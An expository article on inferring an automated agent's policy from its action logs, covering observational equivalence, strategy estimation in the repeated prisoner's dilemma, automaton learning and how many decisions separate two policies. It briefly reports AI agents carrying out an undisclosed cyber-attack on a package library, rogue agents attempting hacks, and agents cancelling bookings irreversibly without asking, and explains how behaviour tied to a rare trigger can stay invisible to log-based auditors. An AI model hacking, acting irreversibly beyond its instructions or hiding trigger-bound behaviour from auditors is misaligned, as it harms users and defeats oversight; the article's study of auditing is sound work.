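# Identifying an autonomous agent's policy from its action logs

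## Policies, action logs and what an outside auditor can see

Identifying an agent's policy from its action log means using a record of what an automated agent did to work out the rule that produced its behaviour. The problem is old in finance and games, where software has placed orders and chosen moves for decades. It has spread since companies began giving language models tools and letting them act for customers. The American broker Robinhood (2026) opened its platform to customers' own AI agents in May 2026. By late September, more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for such agents, which were using the broker's tools almost 30 million times a day. An outside auditor can see, at best, a list of what one of these agents bought and sold.

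A *policy* is a rule that gives an agent's next action, or the probability of each possible action, for every history the agent might face. Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange that runs on its own public blockchain, offers traders a simple policy called a time-weighted average price (TWAP) order. The trader sets an amount and a period, and the exchange's software trades a slice of that amount every 30 seconds until the period ends. Barone and Lillo (2026) report in *Trading in the Sunshine or in the Shade* that in 29% of these orders, traders chose to have the size of each slice vary randomly by up to a fifth. For those orders, the policy gives the probability of each trade size.

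An *action log* is a time-ordered record of what an agent did, without its internal reasoning, code or private inputs. A *trace* is the part of the log that covers one run, such as a day's trading or one web session. Software companies often use "trace" for a much fuller record. Cloudflare's product notice *Agent traces for Think, Flue, and AI SDK instrumented by Agents SDK* (2026) describes traces that list model calls, tool runs and approvals beside each of the agent's turns. These fuller records normally stay with the *operator*, the person or firm that configures and runs the agent. An *outside auditor* is anyone who judges the agent without access to its code, prompts, reasoning or weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

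Outsiders can now read logs of AI agents' actions in several places. *Who's trading your crypto?* (Ang, 2026) lists OKX, Binance and Bybit among the exchanges that have added features for agents. *State of Agentic Traffic* (HUMAN Security, 2026) reports that agent traffic to the sites of the vendor's own customers grew 27% in August. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) reconstructed what some agents had been doing from the public records of a service that scans web addresses, though they graded some of their evidence as only moderately reliable. Code repositories also hold records of what agents did. For *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed cyber-attack on RubyGems*, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) worked entirely from software packages that agents had uploaded to a public library, without seeing the models'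 reasoning. Some programmers publish their agents' logs themselves. Traces (2026), a company with a tool for sharing coding agents' sessions, links a session to every code change its own team proposes.

An AI agent's policy is a property of the whole running system, which includes the language model and the *harness*, the software that gives the model its tools, its memory and a loop in which to act. The best evidence for this comes from *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), a study of two fleets of trading agents that recorded their settings and inputs as well as their trades. In the newer fleet, the harness showed each agent a short list of assets that included the day's top three gainers. Agents picked the third-ranked gainer 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which the list left out, although market conditions for assets on either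 side of the cut were statistically the same. An auditor with only the trades would find a marked preference for the top three gainers and might well attribute it to strategy, when it came from the length of the list.

### Four different questions

Someone who asks what an agent "was really doing" may want to know who or what acted, what rule the agent follows, what goal it pursues, or whether its conduct broke a standard. Answering one of these questions does not always answer the others.

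An agent's behaviour can be clear even when its model and operator are unknown. An October 2026 entry in *Incident Investigations*, a series from Transluce, the nonprofit lab behind the web-scan study, describes what looks like an agent searching historical newspapers across five archives, and lists both the model and the operator as unknown. Names that appear in a log are also weak evidence of an agent's identity. In *We found a Chinese fleet*, Eicher, Elasky and colleagues (2026) followed agents on the Chinese company Tencent's cloud that sometimes called themselves Claude, the name of Anthropic's model, and judged that the agents were probably mistaken.

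Even when an auditor knows which account was used, a person may have made the decision. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) examined ten cryptocurrency projects that advertise AI investment agents. Four of them had public wallets, so anyone could follow the transactions, but the researchers could not verify for any of the four whether software had acted alone or a human had signed. Ordinary retail products raise the same difficulty. The in-app agents that Robinhood announced in September 2026 by default ask the customer to approve each trade, but the customer can switch this off, and the list of trades could look the same either way.

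A rule is also different from an aim. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, imagine two customer-service agents that both finish with a "satisfied" rating. One asks questions and works towards a solution, and the other gives a refund at once. The two may well have the same aim but follow different rules. The same rule can also serve different aims. A trader who buys in small, even slices may want to avoid pushing up the price, or may just be following a client's exact instructions.

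Checking whether an agent broke a standard can be easier than identifying its policy, but it can also be impossible. An auditor can check a cap on daily purchases from a single total, without knowing the rule the agent follows. Suppose instead that a person must approve each payment. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which uses "policy" to mean a compliance rule of this sort, allows three verdicts: comply, violate and undecidable. If the log has no field for approvals, the verdict is undecidable, however many payments the log records.

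### The records an auditor may hold

How far anyone gets with these questions depends on the record. The main kinds, from poorest to richest, look like this in a financial market:

| Record | What it contains | Who normally holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Totals | Profit, volume or number of actions over a period | Often the public, through leaderboards and marketing |
| Trade log | Each completed trade, with its time, price and size | The customer and the broker; everyone, on a public blockchain |
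| Order log | Every order placed, changed or cancelled, as well as the trades | Exchanges, brokers and regulators |
| Log with inputs | The actions, plus what the agent received before each one, such as prices, messages and instructions | The operator and its software suppliers |

Other fields have rough equivalents. A shop, for example, has sales figures, a list of completed payments and a web server log of every request, including failed ones.

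Order records show more than trade records because a cancelled order produces no trade. *Public Trader Identity* (2026), a study of Hyperliquid, used completed trades and standing quotes to predict prices. It suggests that cancellations and rejected orders may carry further information, but leaves testing this to later work.

The main order log in the United States is the Consolidated Audit Trail. *Consolidated Audit Trail*, guidance from FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, says the trail collects every order, cancellation, modification and execution for shares and exchange-listed options across all US markets. Regulators can use the trail, but it is not open to the public. It has also become less complete. Since February 2025 brokers have not had to report the names, addresses and birth years of certain individual customers. Markets Media's *SEC Deletes CAT Data Older than Three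 Years* (2026) reported that in March 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved cost cuts that allow older data to be deleted. In April the SEC (2026) asked for public comment on a comprehensive review of the trail.

Hyperliquid is unusual, and useful to researchers, because it publicly records every order, change and cancellation, including those the exchange rejects. Each record includes the address of the account that made the request. Barone and Lillo point out that an address does not reveal its owner, and that one trader can hold several.

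An agent's inputs are the hardest data for an outside auditor to obtain. In a game such as chess, an observer can work them out because the moves so far determine the position on the board. *Playstyle* research assumes this kind of access. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of how video-game agents play, counts the state of the game among the directly observable signals. A market auditor can recover past prices but cannot recover the news an agent read or the instructions its client typed. An auditor who obtains those instructions has more than an action log and is no longer quite an outsider.

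### Three agents that buy 1,000 shares

Suppose three trading agents each buy 1,000 shares of the same company on the same day, at the same average price of $50.

Agent A buys 100 shares every half hour from 10:00 to 14:30. Agent B buys 100 shares whenever other traders have just sold heavily, until it has 1,000. Agent C follows A's rule but sells everything it holds if the price ever falls 10% below the day's opening price. On the day in question, the price never drops more than 3%.

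An auditor who has only totals sees 1,000 shares and $50,000 for each of the three agents, and so cannot tell them apart. Cherep and colleagues show that, more generally, a measurement *M* does not identify a property of interest φ if there are two policies π₁ and π₂ with *M*(π₁) = *M*(π₂) but φ(π₁) ≠ φ(π₂). The researchers propose looking at the sequence of actions as well as the result.

The remedy works for B. A trade log with timestamps shows purchases bunched together, perhaps four between 10:40 and 10:55 and then none until after noon, which rules out A's half-hourly schedule. To learn what B was responding to, the auditor has to compare its purchases with the market's record of everyone else's trades. Timing also helps distinguish rules in real data. When Barone and Lillo reconstructed 4.3 million large orders that traders had split up without announcing them, they found 17% of the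 volume in the first twentieth of an order's duration and 18% in the last, compared with the 5% that an even schedule would put in each.

The remedy fails for A and C. Their trade logs are identical because the two agents differ only in C's extra rule, which was never triggered. An order log might help if C's operator had lodged the rule with the exchange as a standing order to sell at 10% down. If the rule exists only in C's own software, the exchange never receives it, so the order log would not contain it.

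This situation arises in ordinary trading. Barone and Lillo studied TWAP orders, which trade by the clock as A does, and found that traders cancelled 34% of them before they finished. The public record shows when each order was cancelled but not why, and until then its trades could look the same as those of an order that would run to the end. Hyperliquid has since added trigger prices to these orders, so traders can now include some price conditions in the order itself. Robinhood plans a feature called Loops, in which an agent can check the market every morning and trade only when certain conditions hold. If two Loops had different conditions and neither set was met that day, both would leave the same empty trade log.

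Economists have exact terms for what the auditor can conclude here. In *The Identification Zoo*, a survey of identification, Lewbel (2018) starts by assuming that the investigator knows everything that unlimited data of the available kind could reveal, then asks what would still be unknown. Applied to agents, two policies are *observationally equivalent* if they produce the same probabilities for everything the log can record. A and C are equivalent on any log of days without a 10% fall, a condition that the next section states formally. A policy is *identifiable* if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it uniquely. If the auditor knows that the agent must be A, B or C, then B is identifiable from trade logs compared with market data.

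A policy is *partially identified* if the data narrow the possibilities without reducing them to one. For example, a log left by A rules out B but not A or C. Lewbel gives the example of household budgets: if the data show only that households spend on average 30% of their budget on food, the share for clothing must be between zero and 70%. With totals alone, the policy is not even partially identified, because the auditor cannot rule out any of the three agents.

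An auditor's conclusions depend heavily on which candidate policies they consider. Suppose the candidates also include an agent D, which buys by the clock but would double its holding after a 10% fall. A log left by A now fits three policies that would do opposite things in a crash. A real auditor cannot list every possible policy, but can still tell from the log that this agent buys on the half hour on ordinary days. That may be enough to assess its effect on everyday trading, but it is almost no help in predicting what the agent would do in a crash.

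A longer log does not always help either. Another agent, E, that buys at times its operator picked by hand that morning could match B's log on a single day by luck, but the logs would almost certainly differ after a few months of trading. A's and C's logs, however, would keep matching for as long as the market stayed calm. Lewbel makes the same point about a laboratory experiment in which the experimenter chooses the temperature. Repeating the experiment without end shows how the outcome behaves at every temperature the equipment can reach, but not at temperatures beyond that range, such as a million degrees.

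## When different policies leave the same log

Agents A and C leave the same log in a calm market. The general condition for two policies to do this follows from the probability of a trace.

### The equivalence condition

Suppose an agent and its environment (a market, an opponent, a website) take turns. The agent receives an observation o₁, such as a price, takes an action a₁, receives o₂, and so on for n steps. Write hₜ for the history at step t, meaning everything up to and including oₜ. The policy π gives the probability π(aₜ | hₜ) of each action after each history. The environment gives the probability E(oₜ | hₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) of each new observation. Multiplying these terms gives the probability of the whole trace:

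P(trace | π) = E(o₁) · π(a₁ | h₁) · E(o₂ | h₁, a₁) · π(a₂ | h₂) · … · E(oₙ | hₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁) · π(aₙ | hₙ)

An auditor compares two policies, π and π′, by dividing one product by the other. The environment's terms are the same in both products, so they cancel, leaving the ratio π(aₜ | hₜ) / π′(aₜ | hₜ) for each step. Price moves are therefore not evidence for or against a policy by themselves, but they determine which histories the agent encounters and so which of its choices the auditor sees. On a calm day, every ratio for A and C equals 1, so the product is still 1 after a thousand calm days.

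Two policies are observationally equivalent in a given environment exactly when they give the same action probabilities after every history that occurs with positive probability. If the policies agree after all those histories, the two products match term by term. Conversely, suppose every trace has the same probability under both policies. For each policy, π(aₜ | hₜ) is the probability of reaching hₜ and then taking aₜ, divided by the probability of reaching hₜ. Both probabilities follow from the trace probabilities, so the policies must agree at hₜ. If a history has probability zero, this ratio is 0/0, and the policies can differ there in any way.

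The condition depends on the environment as well as the policies. If a 10% price fall has even a small probability each day, A and C are not strictly equivalent, because unlimited data would contain some falls. They are equivalent if the market halts trading before prices can fall that far, or if the auditor's data cover only calm days. An auditor can't tell from a finite log without a fall whether a fall is impossible or just hasn't happened yet.

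Many policies can produce the same log. Andersen and de Peretti (2020), in *Heuristics in experiments with infinitely large strategy spaces*, consider trading rules that buy or sell depending only on whether each of the last *M* price moves was up or down. There are 2^*M* possible patterns of moves, and therefore 2^(2^*M*) rules. With *M* = 5, there are 32 patterns and about 4.3 billion rules. If a long log contains 20 of the patterns, it shows the response to those 20 but leaves 2¹² = 4,096 possible rules, which differ only in their responses to the other 12.

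Prediction can still be possible when different policies leave the same log. Andersen and de Peretti point out that traders following some rules will buy two steps from now whatever the price does in between. If more than half the traders follow rules that already fix the same choice, to buy or to sell, the market's direction at that step is settled, even if nobody knows which rule each trader follows. The two researchers used simulated traders to look for such moments in ten laboratory markets. Their forecasts were right every time in the market that turned into a clear bubble, though they call that the simplest of the ten cases.

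The condition also concerns the probability of each action, but a log records only the action taken. If an agent has a 30% chance of selling after some history and it sells, the auditor sees the sale but not the probability. Li and Pei (2021), in *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games*, suggest that when a chain store operates in many separate local markets, the distribution of its actions across markets can stand in for the probabilities in each one. An auditor could try the same with many accounts that run the same agent, provided the accounts have similar histories.

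### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Much of the practical experience with this problem comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a laboratory game in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect in each round. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) uses a version in which each player earns 30 points if both cooperate and 17 if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 37 and the other earns nothing.

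Game theorists call a policy a strategy. *Always-cooperate* cooperates whatever the opponent does. *Tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. *Grim trigger* cooperates until the opponent defects, then defects for the rest of the game. Against an opponent who never defects, all three cooperate in every round. They are observationally equivalent in this case because they differ only after the opponent defects.

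Now suppose the opponent defects in rounds 3 and 6 (C = cooperate, D = defect). The table adds two strategies, explained below.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | C | C | D | C | C | D | C |
| Always-cooperate | C | C | C | C | C | C | C |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | C | D | C | C | D |
| Grim trigger | C | C | C | D | D | D | D |
| Two-round trigger | C | C | C | D | D | C | D |
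| Win-stay, lose-shift | C | C | C | D | D | D | C |

Round 4 separates always-cooperate from tit-for-tat and grim trigger, which both defect in response to the opponent's defection in round 3. Round 5 separates tit-for-tat from grim trigger, because the opponent cooperated in round 4 and only tit-for-tat then cooperates again. If the opponent had kept defecting from round 3 onwards, tit-for-tat and grim trigger would both have kept defecting too, and the log could not have distinguished them.

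With more strategies on the list, more than one can still fit the log after round 5. *Two-round trigger* punishes for two rounds and then forgives, so it matches grim trigger until round 6. *Win-stay, lose-shift* repeats its last move if that earned 30 or 37 points and switches if it earned 17 or nothing. Once it has started defecting against a cooperative opponent, it earns 37 a round and keeps defecting, as grim trigger would. The two differ only after the opponent defects a second time. When that happens in round 6, both players defect, and win-stay, lose-shift then switches back to cooperation while grim trigger keeps defecting.

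If an opponent means to cooperate and defects only by accident, in 1% of rounds, the expected wait for the first defection is 1/0.01 = 100 rounds, and there is a 37% chance of seeing none in 100 rounds. Kim, Choi and Baek (2021), in *Win-Stay-Lose-Shift as a self-confirming equilibrium in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied the 16 deterministic strategies that look back one round, in populations where everyone uses the same strategy and slips with a small probability ε. An observer who sees almost nothing but cooperation needs far more than 1/ε observations to tell always-cooperate from win-stay-lose-shift or from a third strategy. An observer who sees almost nothing but defection also has three candidates, including always-defect and a version of grim trigger. Tit-for-tat is easier to recognise because one slip sets off a chain of retaliation. In the long run, two tit-for-tat players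 spend only a quarter of their rounds in mutual cooperation.

Kim and colleagues also found a case where the ambiguity does no harm. Two of the 16 strategies produce mutual cooperation about half the time and mutual defection the other half. An observer deciding how to play against them doesn't need to know which one it faces, because the best reply to either is always to defect. Similarly, an auditor doesn't need to identify the policy when all the remaining candidates call for the same response.

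### Estimating strategies from play

The economists Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette introduced the usual method for estimating strategies from such games in 2011. As Anwar and Georgalos set it out, the researcher first lists some candidate strategies and assumes that each player follows one of them but makes the wrong move with probability γ. If *m* of a player's *n* moves match candidate *k*, then

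P(moves | *k*) = (1 − γ)^*m* · γ^(*n* − *m*)

The researcher then finds the γ, and the share *p*ₖ of players who use each strategy *k*, that make the whole data set most probable, by maximising the sum over all players of ln Σₖ *p*ₖ · P(moves | *k*).

If γ is 0.1 and a player facing the opponent in the table played C, C, C, D, C in the first five rounds, tit-for-tat matches all five moves and scores 0.9⁵ = 0.59. Always-cooperate and grim trigger each match four and score 0.9⁴ × 0.1 = 0.066, so a single mismatch makes a candidate nine times less likely. If neither player had ever defected, all three strategies would score 0.59, and the researcher could divide the shares among them in any way without changing the fit.

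Anwar and Georgalos applied the method to OpenAI's model GPT-5.2 in an experiment with 234 people. Most of them played seven games against the model, with no chat, with chat before each game, or with chat before every round. After each round the game had an 80% chance of continuing. The researchers counted the rounds that came after a defection in the same game, the only rounds in which their cooperative candidates could differ:

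| Chat | Rounds after a defection | GPT-5.2 as tit-for-tat | as grim trigger | as always-cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 90% | 8% | 0% |
| Before each game | 15.8% | 47% | 43% | 5% |
| Before every round | 16.1% | 64% | 0% | 23% |

Anwar and Georgalos attribute the shifts in GPT-5.2's behavior when people could talk to it to the play it encountered, not to a change in strategy, since people defected far less once they could chat. They are just as careful about their human players. When both sides could chat before every round, they classed 40% of people as cooperating unconditionally with the AI, against 15% with a human partner. But GPT-5.2 seldom defected first, so people had little occasion to show whether they would retaliate.

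The inferred policy also depends on the list of candidates, sometimes drastically. *Mixed Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Romero and Rosokha, 2023) describes two analyses of the same data from one of Dal Bó and Fréchette's treatments. One team estimated that 55% of the players used tit-for-tat. Another researcher, with a different list, estimated that 90% used *semi-grim*, a strategy that cooperates after mutual cooperation, defects after mutual defection and otherwise picks at random, with the same odds whichever player defected.

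To check such estimates against known strategies, Romero and Rosokha had people build their strategies explicitly. Each participant set the probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, in steps of one percentage point, which allows about ten billion strategies. The researchers then ran the estimation on the resulting play as if they did not know the strategies. With the list that included semi-grim, the estimation ranked semi-grim among the most popular strategies, although no participant had built it. A list of deterministic strategies did better, but it counted players who had built randomised versions of tit-for-tat, grim trigger and always-defect as users of the plain versions. These results show that a candidate strategy can fit the play well even if nobody is using it.

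One response is to search a much larger family of strategies. *The Ghost in the Machine* (Engle-Warnick, McCausland and Miller, 2004) represents each strategy as a *finite automaton*, a machine with a limited number of internal states and rules for moving between them. Its noisy grim trigger has two states. In the first, the machine cooperates 85% of the time. If the opponent defects, it moves permanently to the second, where it defects 85% of the time. Changing one rule, so that the machine returns to the first state when the opponent cooperates, turns it into a noisy tit-for-tat. The probability of a player's moves is again the product of the probabilities of each move, given the machine's state at the time.

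Engle-Warnick and colleagues assigned a prior probability to each possible number of machines and of states, rather than fixing these numbers beforehand. They then updated the probabilities using games between people, and the results suggested that people used two types of strategy. This approach relies much less on the researcher's guesses about which named strategies people play, but it still relies on prior assumptions, including that the machines are small. Whatever the prior, rounds in which the competing machines would act alike provide no evidence for choosing between them.

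The same problem arises when researchers fit textbook strategies to language models. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five commercial models play 10,000 ten-round games against copies of themselves. They compared each player's moves with four strategies: always-cooperate, always-defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift. Sometimes several strategies fitted perfectly, so the comparison returned a set instead of one label. In most games none did. For those games, the researchers used a trained classifier to pick the closest strategy, and its guesses account for 95% of all the tit-for-tat labels. They therefore report what the play *resembles* and don't claim to have identified the models' strategies.

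A classifier can be confident and still identify the wrong policy. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) trained a classifier on artificial games played by the same four strategies, and set aside predictions with confidence below 0.9 as possible signs of new behaviour. But the classifier divides 100% of its confidence among those four options, so a model following some fifth rule could still score above 0.9 if its play resembled one of them much more than the other three.

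In the experiment in *Observing the Strategies Subjects Identify from Choice Data*, participants built models to fit records of the prisoner's dilemma. When a record fitted several strategies equally well, they tended to infer a punishing one. A human auditor may likewise infer that an agent would retaliate, even when its log contains no retaliation.

### Unrecorded inputs

So far the log has contained everything that the agent reacts to. In practice an agent may also receive a private signal *s*, such as a client's message, a news feed or a line in its prompt. The auditor can then recover at best an average over the possible signals, weighted by how likely each one is given the history:

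average policy(aₜ | hₜ) = Σₛ P(*s* | hₜ) · π(aₜ | hₜ, *s*)

Two more agents buy shares. Agent F buys whenever its client's morning message asks it to, and the client asks on a random half of all days. Agent G receives no messages and tosses a coin each day to decide whether to buy. Both logs show purchases on a random half of days, so no amount of this data can distinguish the agents. But if the client stopped asking, F would stop buying while G would continue.

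A signal that lasts for a while can look like a habit. Suppose a client tells an agent each Monday either to buy all week or to sell all week, with equal odds. The agent follows this instruction and never consults its past trades. In the log, it buys on Mondays half the time and always repeats Monday's action on Tuesday, so to an auditor it appears to copy its last trade. The repetition occurs because Monday's action reveals the instruction, which changes the weights P(*s* | hₜ) in the formula.

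Short instructions can greatly change how an agent plays. Han and colleagues gave each player one line, either "You are cooperative." or "You are selfish", and never showed it to the opponent. At all but the two smallest payoff scales, Alibaba's Qwen3 model cooperated 68 percentage points *less* often when told that it was cooperative. Given the same instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated about 21 points more often at those scales and 22 points less often at the two smallest. The researchers could not explain the reversals. An auditor who had only the moves would average over two very different kinds of play, and would often be wrong when guessing the hidden instruction from the behaviour.

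For anyone who has only the moves, the chats in the GPT-5.2 experiment are also unrecorded inputs, and they may be another reason why the estimates of the model's strategy changed. When players could chat before each game, about 10% of messages set out a grim-trigger rule, and the estimated share of grim trigger in the model's play was 43%. When they could chat before every round, those figures were 1% and zero. Anwar and Georgalos attribute the difference in play to the histories, and they may well be right, but we can't rule out from the moves alone that the model was sometimes keeping to terms it had agreed.

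### Hidden memory

An agent may also keep memory that the log does not show, such as a counter, a file of notes or a summary of past conversations. This memory adds no ambiguity about behaviour if it changes predictably and the log begins with the agent's first action and contains all its inputs. The contents of the memory then follow from the history, so any rule that uses the memory can be restated as a rule that uses only the history.

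Two policies can be indistinguishable if the log starts late. Suppose an opponent defected against a grim-trigger agent in round 10, and the auditor's log starts in round 20. The agent defects in every recorded round, as an always-defect agent would, and no later round can distinguish the two. The agent's state at the start of the log acts as an unrecorded input that never changes.

Even with a complete log, an auditor cannot tell how the agent's memory is organised. Engle-Warnick and colleagues note that a machine behaves the same if its states are renumbered or if states it can never reach are added, so they choose one standard machine to represent each group of equivalent ones. An auditor who only wants to predict behaviour can do the same without losing accuracy, but the chosen machine does not necessarily describe the agent's software.

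Edward F. Moore studied the general problem in 1956 by imagining an experimenter who feeds inputs into a sealed machine with finitely many states and watches the outputs. Moore proved that, for any machine and any finite experiment, another machine would have given the same results but would behave differently under some further test. One can build this second machine by adding enough states to count the steps of the experiment and change the behaviour afterwards. A known limit on the number of states helps the experimenter by narrowing the possible machines, much as a candidate list narrows the possibilities for an economist. If every state is also reachable from every other, a long enough experiment will determine the machine's behaviour completely.

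Unlike Moore's experimenter, an auditor reading a log cannot choose the inputs. The auditor also faces a computational problem. Finding *some* machine that fits the log is easy, since a machine can simply store the log, but such a machine would be useless for predicting anything new. In 1978 the computer scientist E. Mark Gold proved that deciding whether a machine with at most a given number of states fits the data is NP-complete, and nobody knows a fast general method for any NP-complete problem. An auditor might therefore have enough data to single out the smallest machine and still be unable to compute it.

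In 1987 the computer scientist Dana Angluin published an algorithm that avoids this obstacle by choosing input sequences and testing what the machine does after each one. It can also propose a complete model to a teacher, who must either confirm it or give an example where it fails. The algorithm treats two histories as leading to the same state until it finds a continuation after which the outputs differ. Each failed proposal reveals at least one new state, so a machine with *n* states needs at most *n* proposals. The total number of tests and proposals grows only polynomially with the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample.

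In the prisoner's dilemma, someone who could question the agent would not have to wait about 100 rounds for an accidental defection. They could ask for its next move after the opponent plays "cooperate, defect" and after "cooperate, defect, cooperate". The two answers together distinguish always-cooperate, tit-for-tat and grim trigger. An outside auditor who has only a log can't ask either question, and behaviour tied to a rare trigger may never appear in that log. Someone who can send the agent test inputs can ask what it does in chosen situations, but has no teacher to confirm that a finished model is correct and must rely on further tests.

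Language-model agents fit this theory imperfectly because their choices are partly random and their memories are often large. Koohestani, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?*, model such an agent as a control program with a memory and a random component, such as a language model, that selects among permitted actions. If the memory is bounded, a finite automaton can describe the set of possible traces, so engineers can calculate the probability of reaching an unsafe state. If the agent can read and rewrite an unlimited memory, some questions about its behaviour have no general solution. But the analysis relies on known limits on the agent's memory and control program, which an outside auditor would first have to obtain.

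### When the agent cannot tell two situations apart

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) also uses the term "observationally equivalent", but applies it to what an agent can see. A *world* in the paper specifies the records, the tools, the user and the operator's standing instructions. For example, a user tells an assistant to cancel "the flight reservation for Sophia Silva", and one world has a single matching reservation while another has two. Two worlds with the same request are observationally equivalent if, whatever has happened so far, every lookup the agent is allowed to make returns results with the same probabilities in both.

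Zhao and colleagues prove that in two equivalent worlds, any policy has the same probability of acting before it first asks the user a question. At each step, the same transcript leads to the same choice of lookup, which returns the same results with the same probabilities, so the next transcript matches too. If the worlds are only nearly equivalent, and no set of possible transcripts differs in probability by more than ε between them, the probabilities of acting differ by at most ε. They also prove that any added check that reads the transcript, such as a warning in the prompt or a program that reviews each action, reduces the probability of acting by the same amount in both equivalent worlds. Such a check therefore cannot make the agent more careful only in the world with two reservations.

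An auditor compares different policies in the same environment, so the environment's terms cancel. Zhao and colleagues instead hold the policy fixed and compare different worlds, which cancels the policy's terms. Their result therefore limits what an agent can do with the information it has, but not what an auditor can learn about the agent. An auditor with the full booking records could see at once that there were two reservations.

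Their experiments come close to the equivalent case, though details of the records could still differ. When a search tool returned only the first match, 36 language-model agents cancelled or took a similar irreversible step in 79% of runs with two matching records and in 80% of runs with one. When the tool listed both records, they did so in 20% of runs. Three of the newest models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, took such a step in 93% to 100% of runs when the tool hid the second record, and in none when it showed one record and reported that there were two.

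If a log lists these agents' cancellations but omits the search results, the newest models look reckless with one search tool and cautious with the other. An auditor could easily conclude that the operator had changed the agent between the two periods, when only the search tool had changed.

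## How many observations it takes to tell two policies apart

No amount of data from a calm market can separate agents A and C, but enough data can separate policies that respond differently to situations in the log. How much an auditor needs depends on how large the difference is and how often it appears. For example, agent G tosses a fair coin each day to decide whether to buy. Suppose agent H tosses a biased coin and buys on 55% of days, and an auditor wants to know which of the two is trading in an account.

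### Evidence per decision

The *likelihood ratio* is the log's probability under H divided by its probability under G. On any day, H is 0.55/0.50 = 1.1 times as likely as G to buy and 0.45/0.50 = 0.9 times as likely not to, so the ratio rises by a tenth with every purchase and falls by a tenth with every day without one. After 100 days with 55 purchases, the ratio is 1.1⁵⁵ × 0.9⁴⁵ = 1.65, which is weak evidence for H even though H would make 55 purchases on average. After 1,000 days with 550 purchases, it is about 150. The probability of H also depends on the base rate, which is how common agents following H were to begin with.

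Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. If the agent really follows π, the average amount that each decision adds to the sum is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

D(π ‖ π′) = Σₐ π(a) · ln[π(a) / π′(a)]

For H against G, this is 0.55 × ln 1.1 + 0.45 × ln 0.9, or about 0.005 *nats* per decision. A nat is a unit of evidence measured with natural logarithms, and each one multiplies the likelihood ratio by about 2.7.

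In the sequential test that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, the auditor updates the ratio after every decision and stops when it reaches an upper or a lower limit. For a 5% chance of error on each side, the limits are 0.95/0.05 = 19 and 1/19. If the agent is H, the test ends at the upper limit 95% of the time and at the lower one 5% of the time, so the total evidence at the end averages 0.95 × ln 19 − 0.05 × ln 19 = 2.65 nats. At 0.005 nats per decision, the test takes about 530 decisions on average, or a little over two years of trading days. A test of fixed length would need about 1,080.

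The number of decisions rises steeply as the policies get closer:

| Rival's share of purchases, against 50% | Evidence per decision (nats) | Decisions needed on average |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.0002 | 13,200 |
| 55% | 0.005 | 530 |
| 60% | 0.02 | 130 |
| 75% | 0.13 | 20 |

Halving a small difference between two policies roughly quadruples the number of decisions needed to tell them apart. The test also needs more decisions when the policies differ only in rare situations. If G and H differ only in situations that make up 1% of decisions, the average evidence per decision falls to 0.00005 nats and the test needs about 53,000 decisions, or about 210 years of daily trading.

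Wald's limits remain valid when an auditor checks the total after every decision, but an ordinary p-value (the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect) does not. Barton and colleagues recalculated one p-value as their trading agents produced new data, and it went from 0.0067 to 0.19 and then to 0.0277. Anyone who had stopped at the first value would have reported a strong effect.

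### What makes a log worth less

These figures assume two known policies, independent decisions and an agent that never changes. Real logs usually break all of these assumptions.

With many candidate policies, one may fit well by luck. A safe rule for 1,000 candidates is to accept one only when its likelihood is at least 1,000/0.05 = 20,000 times that of every rival. That takes 9.9 nats, or about 2,000 decisions at 0.005 nats each, a modest increase for so many candidates. Close rivals are a bigger problem, and a long list tends to include them. If one candidate buys 55% of the time and another 54%, even the simple two-way test needs about 13,000 decisions.

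Dependence between successive actions can increase the number of observations needed even more. Suppose both agents tend to repeat themselves. After a purchase, G buys again with probability 0.90 and H with probability 0.91. After a day without a purchase, their probabilities of buying are 0.10 and 0.11. In the long run they still buy on 50% and 55% of days, but most decisions repeat the last one. The evidence per decision drops to 0.00056 nats. The test then needs about 4,750 decisions, nine times as many as before, so an auditor who treated the days as independent would stop much too soon.

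Each of these agents is a *Markov chain*, a process whose next step depends only on its current state. Often an auditor has a single reference policy and wants to know whether the log fits it or comes from something clearly different. In 2018, Constantinos Daskalakis, Nishanth Dikkala and Nick Gravin began the study of this question for an observer who sees one run of a chain and can't restart it. Geoffrey Wolfer and Aryeh Kontorovich later showed that the log length needed depends only on the reference chain. The log must be longer if that chain's rarest state is rarer, or if its starting state affects later steps for longer. An auditor could therefore estimate the length before opening the log. But these results require a list of possible states, and for a language model reading market data the auditor would have to invent a much simplified list.

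Trades also depend on each other because they share a market. Barton and colleagues found that treating each position as a separate observation made their margins of error about 2.5 times too narrow. Margins shrink with the square root of the sample size, so 600 such trades were only as informative as about 100 independent ones.

The agent may also change partway through the log, for example when its operator edits the prompt or its supplier updates the model. If an agent buys half the time for 500 decisions and then 60% of the time for another 500, the evidence from the two halves almost exactly cancels in a test of 50% against 60%. Wald's test would probably stop within the first half and correctly choose 50%, but that answer would be wrong for the second half.

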